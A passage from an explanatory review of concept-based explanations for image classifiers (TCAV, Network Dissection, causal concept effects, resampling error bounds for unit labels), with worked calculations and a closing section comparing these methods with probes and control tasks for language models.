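| art gallery (27.4) | binder (42.6), drawing (10.8), painting (10.5), frame (2.5), sculpture (0.7) |
| indoor store (20.4) | shanties (72.5), patty (18.5), bookcase (13.5), shelf (4.2), cup (1.3) |
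| water park (38.3) | roller coaster (73.0), hot tub (59.1), playground (44.9), ride (38.0), swimming pool (36.7) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. In this table, that rule would leave no concepts to explain bathrooms or kitchens, only binders to explain art galleries, and only shanties to explain indoor stores. It would remove paintings, sculptures and shelves. The remaining concepts are mostly large things that fill a picture. Small objects such as cups probably contribute little to the next-to-last layer of a ResNet because that layer averages over the whole picture.

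Some of the gaps are also too small to matter. "Ride" is 0.3 points harder than "water park", and "toilet" is 3.4 points harder than "bathroom". A different sample of images could easily reverse the first gap, and perhaps the second.

### Can a class depend on concepts harder than itself?

The reason for the rule is that a concept can only explain a prediction if the network first detects the concept and then uses it to recognise the class. If the network is worse at detecting toilets than bathrooms, it can't be recognising bathrooms from toilets alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

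The word "alone" is needed because several weak detectors can combine into a strong one. Suppose every bathroom contains a mirror, a towel, a sink, a curtain and tiles, while any other picture contains at most one of them. The network has a detector for each object, which responds to 80% of the pictures with the object and 20% of those without it. The detectors make mistakes independently. At a base rate of 1 in 365, a single detector has a normalized precision of 1.1% for its object. All five respond together in 33% of bathrooms and in at most 0.13% of other pictures, so a rule that requires all five has a precision of at least 41% for bathrooms. The class depends entirely on these concepts but is much easier to detect than any of them, because most mirrors, for example, hang in other rooms, where the other four detectors don't help to find them.

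The bird data provide a real example of a large gap in learnability, with a median normalized AP of 2.3% for the features and 65.9% for the species. The gap does not show that the species prediction bypasses the concept layer (the predicted features), because the network in that comparison is a concept bottleneck model, whose species prediction depends on that layer by design. The gap may arise because the 112 features are weak individually and strong together, because the ImageNet activations lack information that the bird network learned, or because the bird network's concept layer carries information beyond the labelled features.

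Another doubt about the measurements is that an ImageNet network may represent scenes differently from the scene classifier being explained. Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the test with activations from a Places365 network and found no significant difference, which largely answers this objection. But they used only the next-to-last layer, and a concept may be easier to detect in earlier layers, where the network may already have used it. In the melanoma model, Nicolson and colleagues found that classifiers for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate in later layers.

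Some concepts also had very few examples. If the researchers split the images as they did for the dataset comparison, a concept with 11 positive images had about seven for training and two for testing, while its classifier had 512 weights to learn. The scene classes had a whole network trained on a far larger collection of scene photographs. Part of the gap between concepts and classes must come from this difference. To estimate how much, an investigator could train the concept classifiers on increasing numbers of images. If a concept's score is still rising when all its images have been used, it may need more examples.

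Missing labels can lower even a perfect classifier's score. Suppose a concept appears in 200 of 10,000 images, but the annotators labelled only 100 of those 200. A perfect classifier ranks all 200 above the rest, but half of its detections count as false alarms. With $N = 27$, its normalized AP is about 21%, well below the median of 37.5% for the scene classes.

The network may also use a cue that only partly matches the label. For example, it might respond to the white, curved porcelain that toilets, sinks and bathtubs share. This would be a good sign of a bathroom but a poor predictor of the label "toilet", since many bathroom images contain such porcelain but no visible toilet. The low learnability of "toilet" would then be a useful warning that the explanation names the wrong thing.

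The comparison is therefore good evidence that many published explanations use concepts that the network has not been shown to detect, but weaker evidence that the explanations are wrong. Before discarding a concept that is hard to learn, such as the medical ones that were harder to separate than rulers in the melanoma experiment, an investigator should check for missing labels and too few examples.

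### A readable concept that the network does not use

A concept can also be easy to learn yet have no influence on the class. Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple version of their Elements dataset. Each shape is a square, circle, triangle or plus sign, is red, green or blue, and is spotted, striped or solid. Every combination of two or three properties is a class, so an image can belong to several classes at once. An accurate network has to detect each property, and the researchers know which properties define each class.

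They trained networks on three versions of the dataset that differ only in how often red and triangles occur together, then compared the concept vectors for the two properties.

| Training images | Cosine similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|
| every combination is equally likely | no positive association |
| only triangles can be red | small and positive |
| red and triangle always occur together | almost as high as that of "red" with itself |

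For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles should matter. In the first network, only these two concepts had high TCAV scores in several layers. In the second, "red" also had a high score. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the second network uses red to recognise striped triangles.

Nicolson and colleagues argue that the network probably doesn't use red. It correctly classified all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contained striped triangles. In the second version, triangles can still be green or blue, so a network that required red would have missed some of them. This is convincing evidence that the network doesn't need red, but a network that treated red as mild extra evidence could also have passed the test. Recolouring a striped triangle from blue to red and measuring the change in the class score would show whether this network does.

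The probe images could explain the misleading score. The concept images for "red" contain four red shapes, drawn only from combinations that the dataset allows, so in the second version all four are triangles. The random counterexamples contain all sorts of shapes, so the classifier can separate the two sets by shape as well as by colour. The vector for "red" would then point partly towards triangles even if the network represented colour and shape separately.

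Using green and blue triangles as counterexamples would remove the shape difference. The third version has no such images because every triangle is red. An investigator would have to make images unlike any the network has seen, and the network's response to them might not show how it treats ordinary images.

The vectors for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative cosine similarity. Each shape has only one colour, so the vector for "red" also stands for "not blue" and "not green". Moving the activations towards red can therefore raise a class score by moving them away from blue.

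A concept may even be readable only because of the probe, since a classifier with many weights can learn patterns of its own. Researchers who probe language models use control tasks to detect this. In Elements, though, the network does detect red, because classes such as "red triangles" depend on it. A network can therefore use a concept for one class and not for another.

### Editing the image

The most direct way to answer that question is to change the concept in the image and leave everything else the same. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

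$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here $I$ is an image, and $do(C=1)$ means that the investigator adds the concept to the image rather than selecting images that already contain it. If bicycles and cars often appear together, images selected because they contain cars will also show more bicycles, whereas adding a car to an image adds nothing else.

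Goyal and colleagues tested the difference on images of a single bar. The class was the bar's direction, horizontal or vertical, and the concept was its colour, red or green. One dataset had balanced colours. In the other, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. They drew the bars themselves, so they could change the colour and keep everything else fixed.

| | Balanced colours | Colours linked to direction |
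|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing the colour | 0 | 0 |
| TCAV score for colour | 0 | 1.0 |

With enough training images, both networks learned to ignore a bar's colour when making predictions. TCAV gave the right answer for the balanced data and the worst possible answer for the linked data.

A small calculation reproduces both scores. Suppose a layer has one activation for direction (1 for vertical) and one for colour (1 for green), and the score for "vertical" depends only on the first, with gradient $(1, 0)$. In the linked dataset, with equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, green bars have average activations of $(0.9, 1)$ and red bars $(0.1, 0)$. The concept vector is the difference, $(0.8, 1)$, and the derivative is $0.8$ for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. In the balanced dataset the averages are $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0)$, so the concept vector is $(0, 1)$ and the derivative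 is zero. TCAV counts only positive derivatives, so the score is 0. If this is what happened, the error came from the images that defined "green", and balanced concept images would have corrected it without changing the network.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a 2022 survey, describes TCAV as capturing an association between a concept and a prediction, and the causal concept effect as capturing a causal relationship. The survey is right about the concept, but part of TCAV is causal, because the gradient shows how the class score changes after a tiny step along the concept vector. The association enters earlier, when the investigator learns the vector from images in which the concept occurs together with other things.

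The edit is much harder to make in photographs. Testing whether a classifier for "doctor" relies on men would require replacing each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues approximate such edits with a variational autoencoder, an image-generating model that they condition on the concept. Because the autoencoder learns from the classifier's own training images, it can pick up the same correlations and generate a car when conditioned on "bicycle". They acknowledge that the approach probably doesn't remove such confounding completely, and they check it on datasets where they can make exact edits.

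Their definition also assumes that an investigator can change one concept without changing another. This assumption fails for concepts that exclude each other. Making a blue shape red removes the blue, so the investigator has to compare blue with red. For such cases, Goyal and colleagues define the effect for a pair of values.

An average effect of zero can also result from large effects that cancel. If adding a car raises the score for "bicycle" by 0.3 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the average is zero although the network responds to cars. This isn't the case for the bar network, since its predictions didn't change for the individual pairs. With photographs, it would make sense to report the spread of the differences as well as their average.

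### Switching units off and on

Researchers can change a network's units without editing photographs. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 of 512 units most important for recognising ski resorts, accuracy for that class fell close to guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it only from 81.4% to 77.7%, so the 20 units were almost enough on their own to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The choice of units is unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers ranked them on training images and measured accuracy on held-out ones.

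The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered average accuracy on that class to 53.0%, where guessing gives 50%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Units important to many classes also tended to match a labelled concept better than units important to one class or none.

Removing a unit from a classifier gives only weak evidence that the unit's label is correct. Image generators allow a better test because the concept appears in their output. Bau and colleagues labelled the units of a network that generates pictures of outdoor churches, then switched off 20 units labelled "tree". More than half of the tree pixels disappeared, while other objects stayed intact. The network also drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

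Switching on 20 "door" units also made doors appear in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. If the "tree" units had really controlled greenness, altering them would probably have changed grass as well, and a viewer would have noticed.

A classifier outputs only class scores, so an investigator has to combine unit removal with controlled images to get similar evidence. For the X-ray model, the investigator would switch off the "lung opacity" unit and measure the effect on two sets of images, one with opacity but no hospital markings and the other with markings but no opacity. If the pneumonia score falls only for the second set, the unit responds to the markings and its label is wrong.

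### What people can recognise

A correct explanation may be of little use if its readers can't find the concepts in the picture. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked those it contained. The explanation for each of four scene classes was a weighted sum of these concepts, and its score changed with every tick. Participants then chose the class they thought the model would predict. A separate group saw no concepts, only 10 example images for each class.

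| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Concepts recognised (recall) | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's prediction identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

Guessing among four classes would be right 25% of the time, so all the groups learned something from their explanations. The concepts helped only slightly more than the example images and took longer to use.

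For the concept groups, the researchers calculated class scores from the ticks and took the highest-scoring class as the prediction. They used only photographs for which the correct ticks give the model's prediction, so every wrong prediction comes from a wrong or missing tick. In the practice example, a photograph shows a wall, a floor and a person, and the correct ticks give Scene 1 a score of 6.44 and Scene 3 a score of 4.22. If someone forgets to tick "floor", Scene 1 falls to 4.81, Scene 3 rises to 6.46 and the prediction changes. People would do worse on unselected photographs, for which the explanation and the model sometimes disagree.

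The differences between groups are uncertain because the participants varied a lot. If the published standard deviations describe variation between people, the 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over example images has a standard error of about 7.7 points, so the study can't show whether there is any advantage. The evidence that recall falls from 8 to 32 concepts is much stronger, because the drop is 14.9 points with a standard error of about 6.6.

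The drop in recall may come partly from harder concepts in the longer lists, not only from the number of concepts. The interface for 32 concepts included "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name", which are harder to spot than "wall" or "sky". Showing everyone the same 8 concepts, alone or among 24 others, would separate the two causes. The recall percentages also do not reflect how often people ticked a concept that was absent.

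When asked to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones match the model's predictions more often, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. The preferences support this limit, but the performance results don't point to 32 in particular, because recall was already lower at 16, prediction accuracy barely changed, and nobody performed the task with more than 32.

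The limit also applies to some methods more than others. Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast it with the 1,197 concepts of Network Dissection and the 112 of the bird model. A reader of Network Dissection sees one word per unit, however many concepts are on the list, while someone following a weighted sum has to check every concept in it. The participants had limited experience with machine learning, and the researchers expect that developers debugging a model may accept longer explanations if they are more accurate.

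## Measuring how much an explanation varies under resampling

Two random samples of images from the same dataset usually give slightly different explanations. Investigators can measure this variation by drawing repeated samples from the dataset and comparing the resulting explanations. They need to know how large it is before interpreting a larger change, such as the one Ramaswamy and colleagues found between ADE20k and Pascal.

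### How much a concept vector moves

In TCAV, part of the variation comes from the random counterexamples. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this part by keeping the concept images fixed and training many concept vectors, each with a new set of $N$ random images. They defined the variability of the concept vector as the sum of the variances of its entries.

The calculation is simple if the vector is the difference between two averages, $v = \mu_C - \mu_N$. The concept images stay the same, so $\mu_C$ does not vary. The variance of an average of $N$ independent images is $1/N$ of the variance of a single image, so

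$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{T}{N}$$

where $T$ is the sum of the variances of the layer's activations across random images. Doubling $N$ halves the variance. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance also falls as $1/N$ for vectors from linear classifiers once $N$ is large, provided that the vector approaches a fixed limit and some technical conditions hold.

They tested this with values of $N$ from 10 to 300 and fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to the results. The table shows the fits for one layer of a ResNet-50. The original TCAV code trains with hinge loss, which penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

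| Method | Fitted variance | At $N=10$ | At $N=300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference of averages | $7.24/N + 0.011$ | 0.73 | 0.035 |
| logistic regression | $7.71/N + 0.100$ | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| hinge loss | $3.01/N + 0.488$ | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The three methods can produce vectors of different lengths, so the drop in variance within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows. If the variance were exactly proportional to $1/N$, it would fall by a factor of 30. It falls by a factor of 21 for the difference of averages, which is close, but by only 1.6 for hinge loss. This does not contradict the theory, which describes large $N$, but the vector is unlikely to settle when the original code is run with a few hundred random images. Part of the remaining variance may come from the training procedure, which visits the images in random order.

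These numbers leave out the variation from the concept images. If those were also a random sample, of size $n$, and varied as much as the random images, the variance would be $T/n + T/N$. With $n = 50$ concept images and $N = 2{,}000$ random ones, that is $0.0205\,T$, but repeated runs with the same 50 concept images measure only the second term, $0.0005\,T$. The standard deviation would then be about six times larger than the one measured across runs. In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau confirm that more concept images give a steadier vector. Resampling both the concept images and the random ones in each run would include this variation in the error range.

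### Why the TCAV score may not settle

The derivative for a class image is the dot product of its gradient and the concept vector, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. But the TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives, and its variance did not follow the same law. In the same ResNet-50 layer, with logistic regression, the fitted variance of the score was $0.0396/N + 0.00134$. The standard deviation therefore fell from 0.073 at $N=10$ to 0.038 at $N=300$, whereas a pure $1/N$ law would have given 0.013 at $N=300$.

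Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to class images whose derivative is close to zero. Suppose a class has 100 images. The derivative is clearly positive for 60, clearly negative for 20, and for the other 20 it approaches zero as $N$ grows. Each of those last 20 can come out positive or negative in any run, so the score can lie anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80, however large $N$ is.

How much the score varies within this range depends on whether the borderline images change sign together. If each one is positive in half of the runs, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the score is 0.022. If they all change together, the score is either 0.60 or 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.10. The second case is probably more realistic, because a single concept vector determines all the signs in a run and images of one class tend to have similar gradients.

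The score varies indefinitely only if the derivative's limit is exactly zero. For a large number $N$ of random images, the chance that an image has a positive derivative is approximately $\Phi(t\sqrt{N})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $t$ is the limit of the derivative divided by a measure of its noise. If $t = 0$, the chance is always 50%. If $t = 0.01$, it is 54% with 100 random images, 84% with 10,000 and 99.9% with 90,000. In the second case the derivative's sign does settle eventually, but not with the few hundred random images that investigators typically use. The smoothed score in α-TCAV reduces this variation.

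### Dividing random images into runs

An investigator can average the scores from several runs. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average over $s$ runs is the variance of one run divided by $s$. The fits by Wenkmann and Garreau can be used to estimate how many runs are needed to reach a given standard error. The table gives these estimates for a standard error of 0.02, using the constant part $b$ of each fit, which is the variance that adding more random images does not remove.

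| Model | Method | Standard deviation of one score | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo classifier (ResNet-50) | difference of averages | 0.02 | 1 |
| photo classifier (ResNet-50) | logistic regression | 0.04 | 4 |
| film-review classifier (BERT) | logistic regression | 0.15 | 57 |
| income classifier, concept "male" | hinge loss | 0.31 | 245 |

The income classifier is a small network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. With a standard deviation of 0.31, it would be normal to see a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. The number of runs therefore has to be based on a pilot test of the model being explained.

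Kim and colleagues typically use 500 runs, which would be enough for every row if the runs are independent. Keeping them independent by giving each run its own 50 random images takes 25,000 images. If the runs instead draw from a pool of 1,000, each image appears in 25 runs on average, and the average score describes that pool more than random photographs in general.

Wenkmann and Garreau also divided a fixed total of 2,000 random images into different numbers of runs. The more runs they used, the less the average score varied. They therefore recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of images each to get a stable score. To get a stable vector, for example to remove a bias from a model, they recommend computing the difference of averages with as many random images as possible. The difference of averages is also about 46 times faster to compute than logistic regression, according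 to a measurement they cite.

The number of random images per run can be modest but should not be tiny, because averaging over runs removes random variation but not a systematic shift. In the example with 100 class images, suppose $t$ is 0.2 for the 60 positive images, $-0.2$ for the 20 negative ones and 0 for the rest. With 100 random images per run, the average score is 0.69, close to the 0.70 that it approaches for large $N$. With 10 per run, many of the images with nonzero $t$ also get the wrong sign, and the average is 0.59. Adding more runs of 10 would only make the average steadier around 0.59. One can check for such a shift by doubling the number of images per run and seeing whether the average changes.

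### Error bounds for unit labels

For unit labels, the question is how far a similarity score measured on the probe dataset can be from its value over all the images that the dataset represents. Yan and colleagues derive a bound $r$ on this error for each score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for one concept is at most

$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad r_{\text{AUROC}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

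where $n$ is the number of probe images and $\rho$ is the concept's base rate. AUROC is another name for the inverse AUC, which compares random images with and without the concept.

Three other scores use the accuracy formula, but $n$ counts only some of the images:

| Score | Images that count |
|---|---|
| share of the concept's images that activate the unit | images with the concept |
| share of the unit's active images that contain the concept | images that activate the unit |
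| IoU | images that contain the concept, activate the unit, or both |

Yan and colleagues call the first of these recall and the second precision, the opposite of the usage in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Their summary table gives the number of images as a share of the dataset, while the appendix uses counts, and only counts give sensible bounds.

An investigator compares many concepts, and the bound has to hold for all of them at once. Yan and colleagues achieve this by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/|C|$, where $|C|$ is the number of concepts. For 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, $\ln(2 \times 1{,}000/0.05)$ is 10.6. The bound for accuracy is 0.023 whatever the base rate, but the bound for AUROC depends strongly on it. Here are the results for 0.5% and 12%, which are the base rates of "dog" in ADE20k and Pascal:

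| | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the concept | 50 | 1,200 |
| Bound on the AUROC error | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Images needed for a bound of 0.05 | 426,000 | 20,000 |

An AUROC of 0.90 for the rare concept is therefore compatible with a true value of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The selected label can also be worse than the best one by up to twice the bound, since its score may be too high and the best label's score too low. At 0.5%, that allows a difference of 0.65, so the bound is almost uninformative.

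The bound is a worst case. With 50 concept images, the standard formula gives a standard deviation of 0.041 for the measured AUROC of a unit that does not respond to the concept. Covering 1,000 such estimates at once requires a margin of about 0.17, half the bound, which is still wide enough for a mediocre label to score higher than a good one.

The length of the concept list matters much less in these formulas because it appears inside a logarithm. Going from 1,000 concepts to 20,000 raises the AUROC bound for the rare concept only from 0.33 to 0.37. But longer lists also tend to contain rarer concepts, which raise the bounds far more.

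Yan and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data. In one test, the concept appeared in 0.1% of images, and the unit was active on 90% of those images and 5% of all images. Estimates of AUROC and of the share of concept images that activate the unit had much larger errors than estimates of accuracy and IoU. Yan and colleagues suggest using a different score when concepts are rare.

However, a score can have a small error and still not be useful. In this test the true accuracy is 0.951, and a concept that never appears in any image would have an accuracy of 0.950 for the same unit. Accuracy converges quickly here because almost every image counts as an agreement. The true IoU is only 0.018, so its error can't be large in absolute terms, but with 10,000 images it would typically be 0.006, a third of the true value. For choosing between labels, the error matters relative to the differences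 between concepts' scores, which are also small when concepts are rare.

The IoU bound also does not apply directly to Network Dissection, which counts pixels. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so using the number of pixels as $n$ would give a range that is far too narrow. Resampling whole images avoids this problem.

### Error ranges for regression weights

The regression that explains a class with a list of weighted concepts has a similar weakness. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, point out that nobody can estimate a concept's importance with confidence if the concept is missing from the probe dataset. Ordinary linear regression with a single concept shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. The standard error of the weight is

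$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,\rho(1-\rho)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the class score that the concept does not explain. The quantity $n\rho(1-\rho)$ also appears in the AUROC bound, so a concept at 0.5% again has an error range 4.6 times as wide as one at 12%. If no image contains the concept, the denominator is zero and any weight fits equally well. A regression with a penalty on large weights then sets the weight to zero, whatever the concept's importance.

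Piratla and colleagues propose a method called U-ACE that gives each weight an error range. Like CLIP-Dissect, it uses CLIP to score how well each concept word fits each probe image. It then finds the direction in the network's layer that best reproduces these scores. The angle $\alpha$ measures the remaining mismatch, and $\theta$ is the angle between CLIP's vectors for the word and the image. The concept's activation $m$ and its error $s$ are

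$$m = \cos\theta\cos\alpha, \qquad s = \sin\theta\sin\alpha$$

The error is zero when the layer reproduces CLIP's scores perfectly, since $\alpha$ is then zero, and largest when the layer can't reproduce them at all and the activation is zero. The regression starts by assuming that each weight is near zero, and it allows less deviation for concepts with larger errors. A concept with twice the average error starts with half the spread, so it needs stronger evidence to receive a large weight.

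This helps when the concept list is long. Suppose the one relevant concept has an estimated importance of exactly 1, and the irrelevant concepts get random values around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Any particular irrelevant concept has only a 0.04% chance of exceeding 1, but the relevant concept ranks first in just 65% of cases with 1,000 concepts and 12% with 5,000. For a simplified linear model, Piratla and colleagues prove that the probability of the relevant concept ranking first falls exponentially with the number of concepts under standard regression, while U-ACE gives the irrelevant concepts a score of zero.

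The exponential fall is compatible with the small effect of list length on Yan and colleagues' bounds, because it occurs when the noise stays fixed, and a modest increase in data offsets it. In the example, 44% more images would reduce the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.25, and the relevant concept would then rank first in 85% of cases even with 5,000 concepts.

If the probe images contain no information about a concept, U-ACE's final error range for that concept is the same as its starting range, which is narrow when the concept's error is large. A narrow range around zero can therefore mean that the concept is unimportant or that the probe images contained no information about it.

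Piratla and colleagues also fitted the vectors repeatedly on random samples and used their spread as the error. They found that this measured uncertainty poorly, which they consider unsurprising in a space with so many dimensions. Agreement between repeated fits is therefore weak evidence that a layer encodes the concept.

### A set of likely labels

Yan and colleagues use resampling to show which other labels a unit could easily have received. Their method works with any labelling procedure. It samples the probe images with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, in which some images appear several times and others not at all. It then labels the unit again. After $K$ repetitions, it adds labels to a set, from most to least frequent, until they account for at least $t$ of the $K$ results.

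Suppose 100 resamples give "bus" 62 times, "car" 21 times, "truck" 13 times and "tent" 4 times. With $t = 95$, the set is "bus", "car" and "truck", which together account for 96 results. A single run would have given only one of these words, with no sign that the others were close.

Rare concepts are unstable in this test, as they should be. A concept with a single image in the probe dataset is missing from about 37% of the resamples. One with 10 images usually appears between 4 and 16 times in each resample.

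In their main test, Yan and colleagues applied the method to units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 100 resamples and $t = 95$. Network Dissection gave steadier and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose labels included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues think Network Dissection is steadier because it uses the location of the concept in the image. An appendix compares three networks, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the more recent convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base.

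| Network | Method | Resamples that gave the most frequent label | Labels needed to cover 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

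All the numbers are averages over units. For ConvNeXt-Base, Network Dissection's most frequent label appeared in just over a quarter of the resamples, so a single run provides little information about most of that network's units. The ranking of the two methods also reverses on ConvNeXt-Base, so a stability test on one network is a poor guide to another.

A more stable method is not necessarily more accurate. For example, a method that gave every unit the same label would be perfectly stable. CLIP-Dissect was the more accurate of the two methods on units with known names, though that test used a different network.

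The test takes little compute because the network processes the images only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time with Broden's concepts. With 20,000 words as concepts, resampling took longer than computing the activations (349 seconds against 278), mainly because CLIP-Dissect's score is slow to compute for long concept lists.

Adding probe images also changes the labels. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 units with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 probe images. Across the four sizes, one unit received the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage". They judge that the labels fit better as the dataset grows, but they show only a few examples.

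### What the guarantee is worth

Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the set $S$ contains the desired concept $c^*$. Let $p$ be the probability that a single run gives the wrong label, and $k(S)$ the number of the $K$ resamples whose label is in $S$. The theorem in the main text and the end of its proof in the appendix give different formulas, with $p$ and $1-p$ swapped. Neither formula follows from the proof's first step. Both sum terms from zero to $K - k(S) - 1$, so if all 100 resamples agree, the sum is empty and the bound is zero.

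The first step itself is sound. If $c^*$ is not in $S$, then all $k(S)$ resamples with a label in $S$ were wrong. For independent runs, the probability of at least $k(S)$ errors gives

$$P(c^* \in S) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=0}^{k(S)-1} \binom{K}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

With 100 runs, $k(S) = 95$ and $p = 0.1$, the formula in the main text gives 0.02, while the corrected formula gives a value indistinguishable from 1. Even if each run is wrong 90% of the time, it gives 0.94.

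This is too optimistic, because the runs are not independent as the formula requires. The value of $p$ describes fresh samples of images, but all the resamples come from one dataset. Suppose one dataset in ten is so skewed towards a wrong label that nearly all its resamples return that label, and the other nine almost always give the right one. Then $p$ is about 0.1 and the formula gives almost 1, yet the set misses the right concept for one dataset in ten. The counts measure stability well, but the formula does not convert them into a reliable probability.

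The bound on $p$ also depends on a margin $\Delta$, the amount by which the desired concept's true similarity exceeds that of every other concept. Nobody can observe this margin directly. For near-synonyms such as "bus" and "autobus" it is close to zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For rare concepts, the bound is informative only if the margin is very large. With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and a base rate of 0.5%, even a margin of 0.5 in AUROC gives an uninformative upper bound on $p$ of more than 1.

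### Mistakes that every resample repeats

According to the project page of Yan and colleagues, their results require a finite concept list, probe images drawn independently from the true distribution, and a score between 0 and 1. Their result for the label set also requires the right concept to be on the list.

The X-ray example breaks two of these conditions. In the probe set where opacity and markings occur together as often as in the training images, the unit's IoU with "opacity" was 0.90, although the unit responds only to the markings. This score would stay between about 0.89 and 0.92 when the images are resampled, because the 1,050 images with opacity or markings are enough for a precise estimate. If the concept list has no entry for markings, and no other concept on it overlaps the unit as well as "opacity" does, all 100 resamples return "opacity", so the label set contains only that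 incorrect label.

Collecting ten times as many images from the same hospitals would narrow the range but leave the label unchanged. Repeated TCAV runs on those images would reproduce the bias in the concept vector.

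## The same choices when probing language models

Researchers study language models with methods closely related to concept vectors and unit labels. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers produces a list of activations for every token, typically a few thousand numbers long. A linear probe learns a direction in these activations that separates two sets of texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, just as TCAV learns one that separates striped photographs from random ones. Researchers can also add the direction, then called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes, to see whether its answers change.

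The features of a sparse autoencoder are a counterpart to units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it most, so the label depends on the collection of texts, much as the label of unit 257 depended on the collection of images.

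| Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|
| probe images | prompts and answers from which the probe learns |
| random counterexamples | neutral prompts, or prompts that ask for the opposite |
| concept set | the hypotheses that an investigator thinks of testing |
| learnability of a concept | accuracy of the probe on new texts |
| change in the class score along a concept vector | change in the answer after steering |

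### Comparing a probe with random labels

A probe can predict a property accurately because the model's activations encode it, or because the probe learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

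| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| network with a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the larger network learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer.

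The result depends on how the researchers randomise the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task, which makes the task little more than memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had shown to be the most selective looked like the least selective because it reached 74.5% on random tags. One explanation is that the activations contain the information needed for the control task, since each word's random tag depends only on which word it is.

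A more recent control uses random labels to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the study shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC (area under the ROC curve) difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detect more than position.

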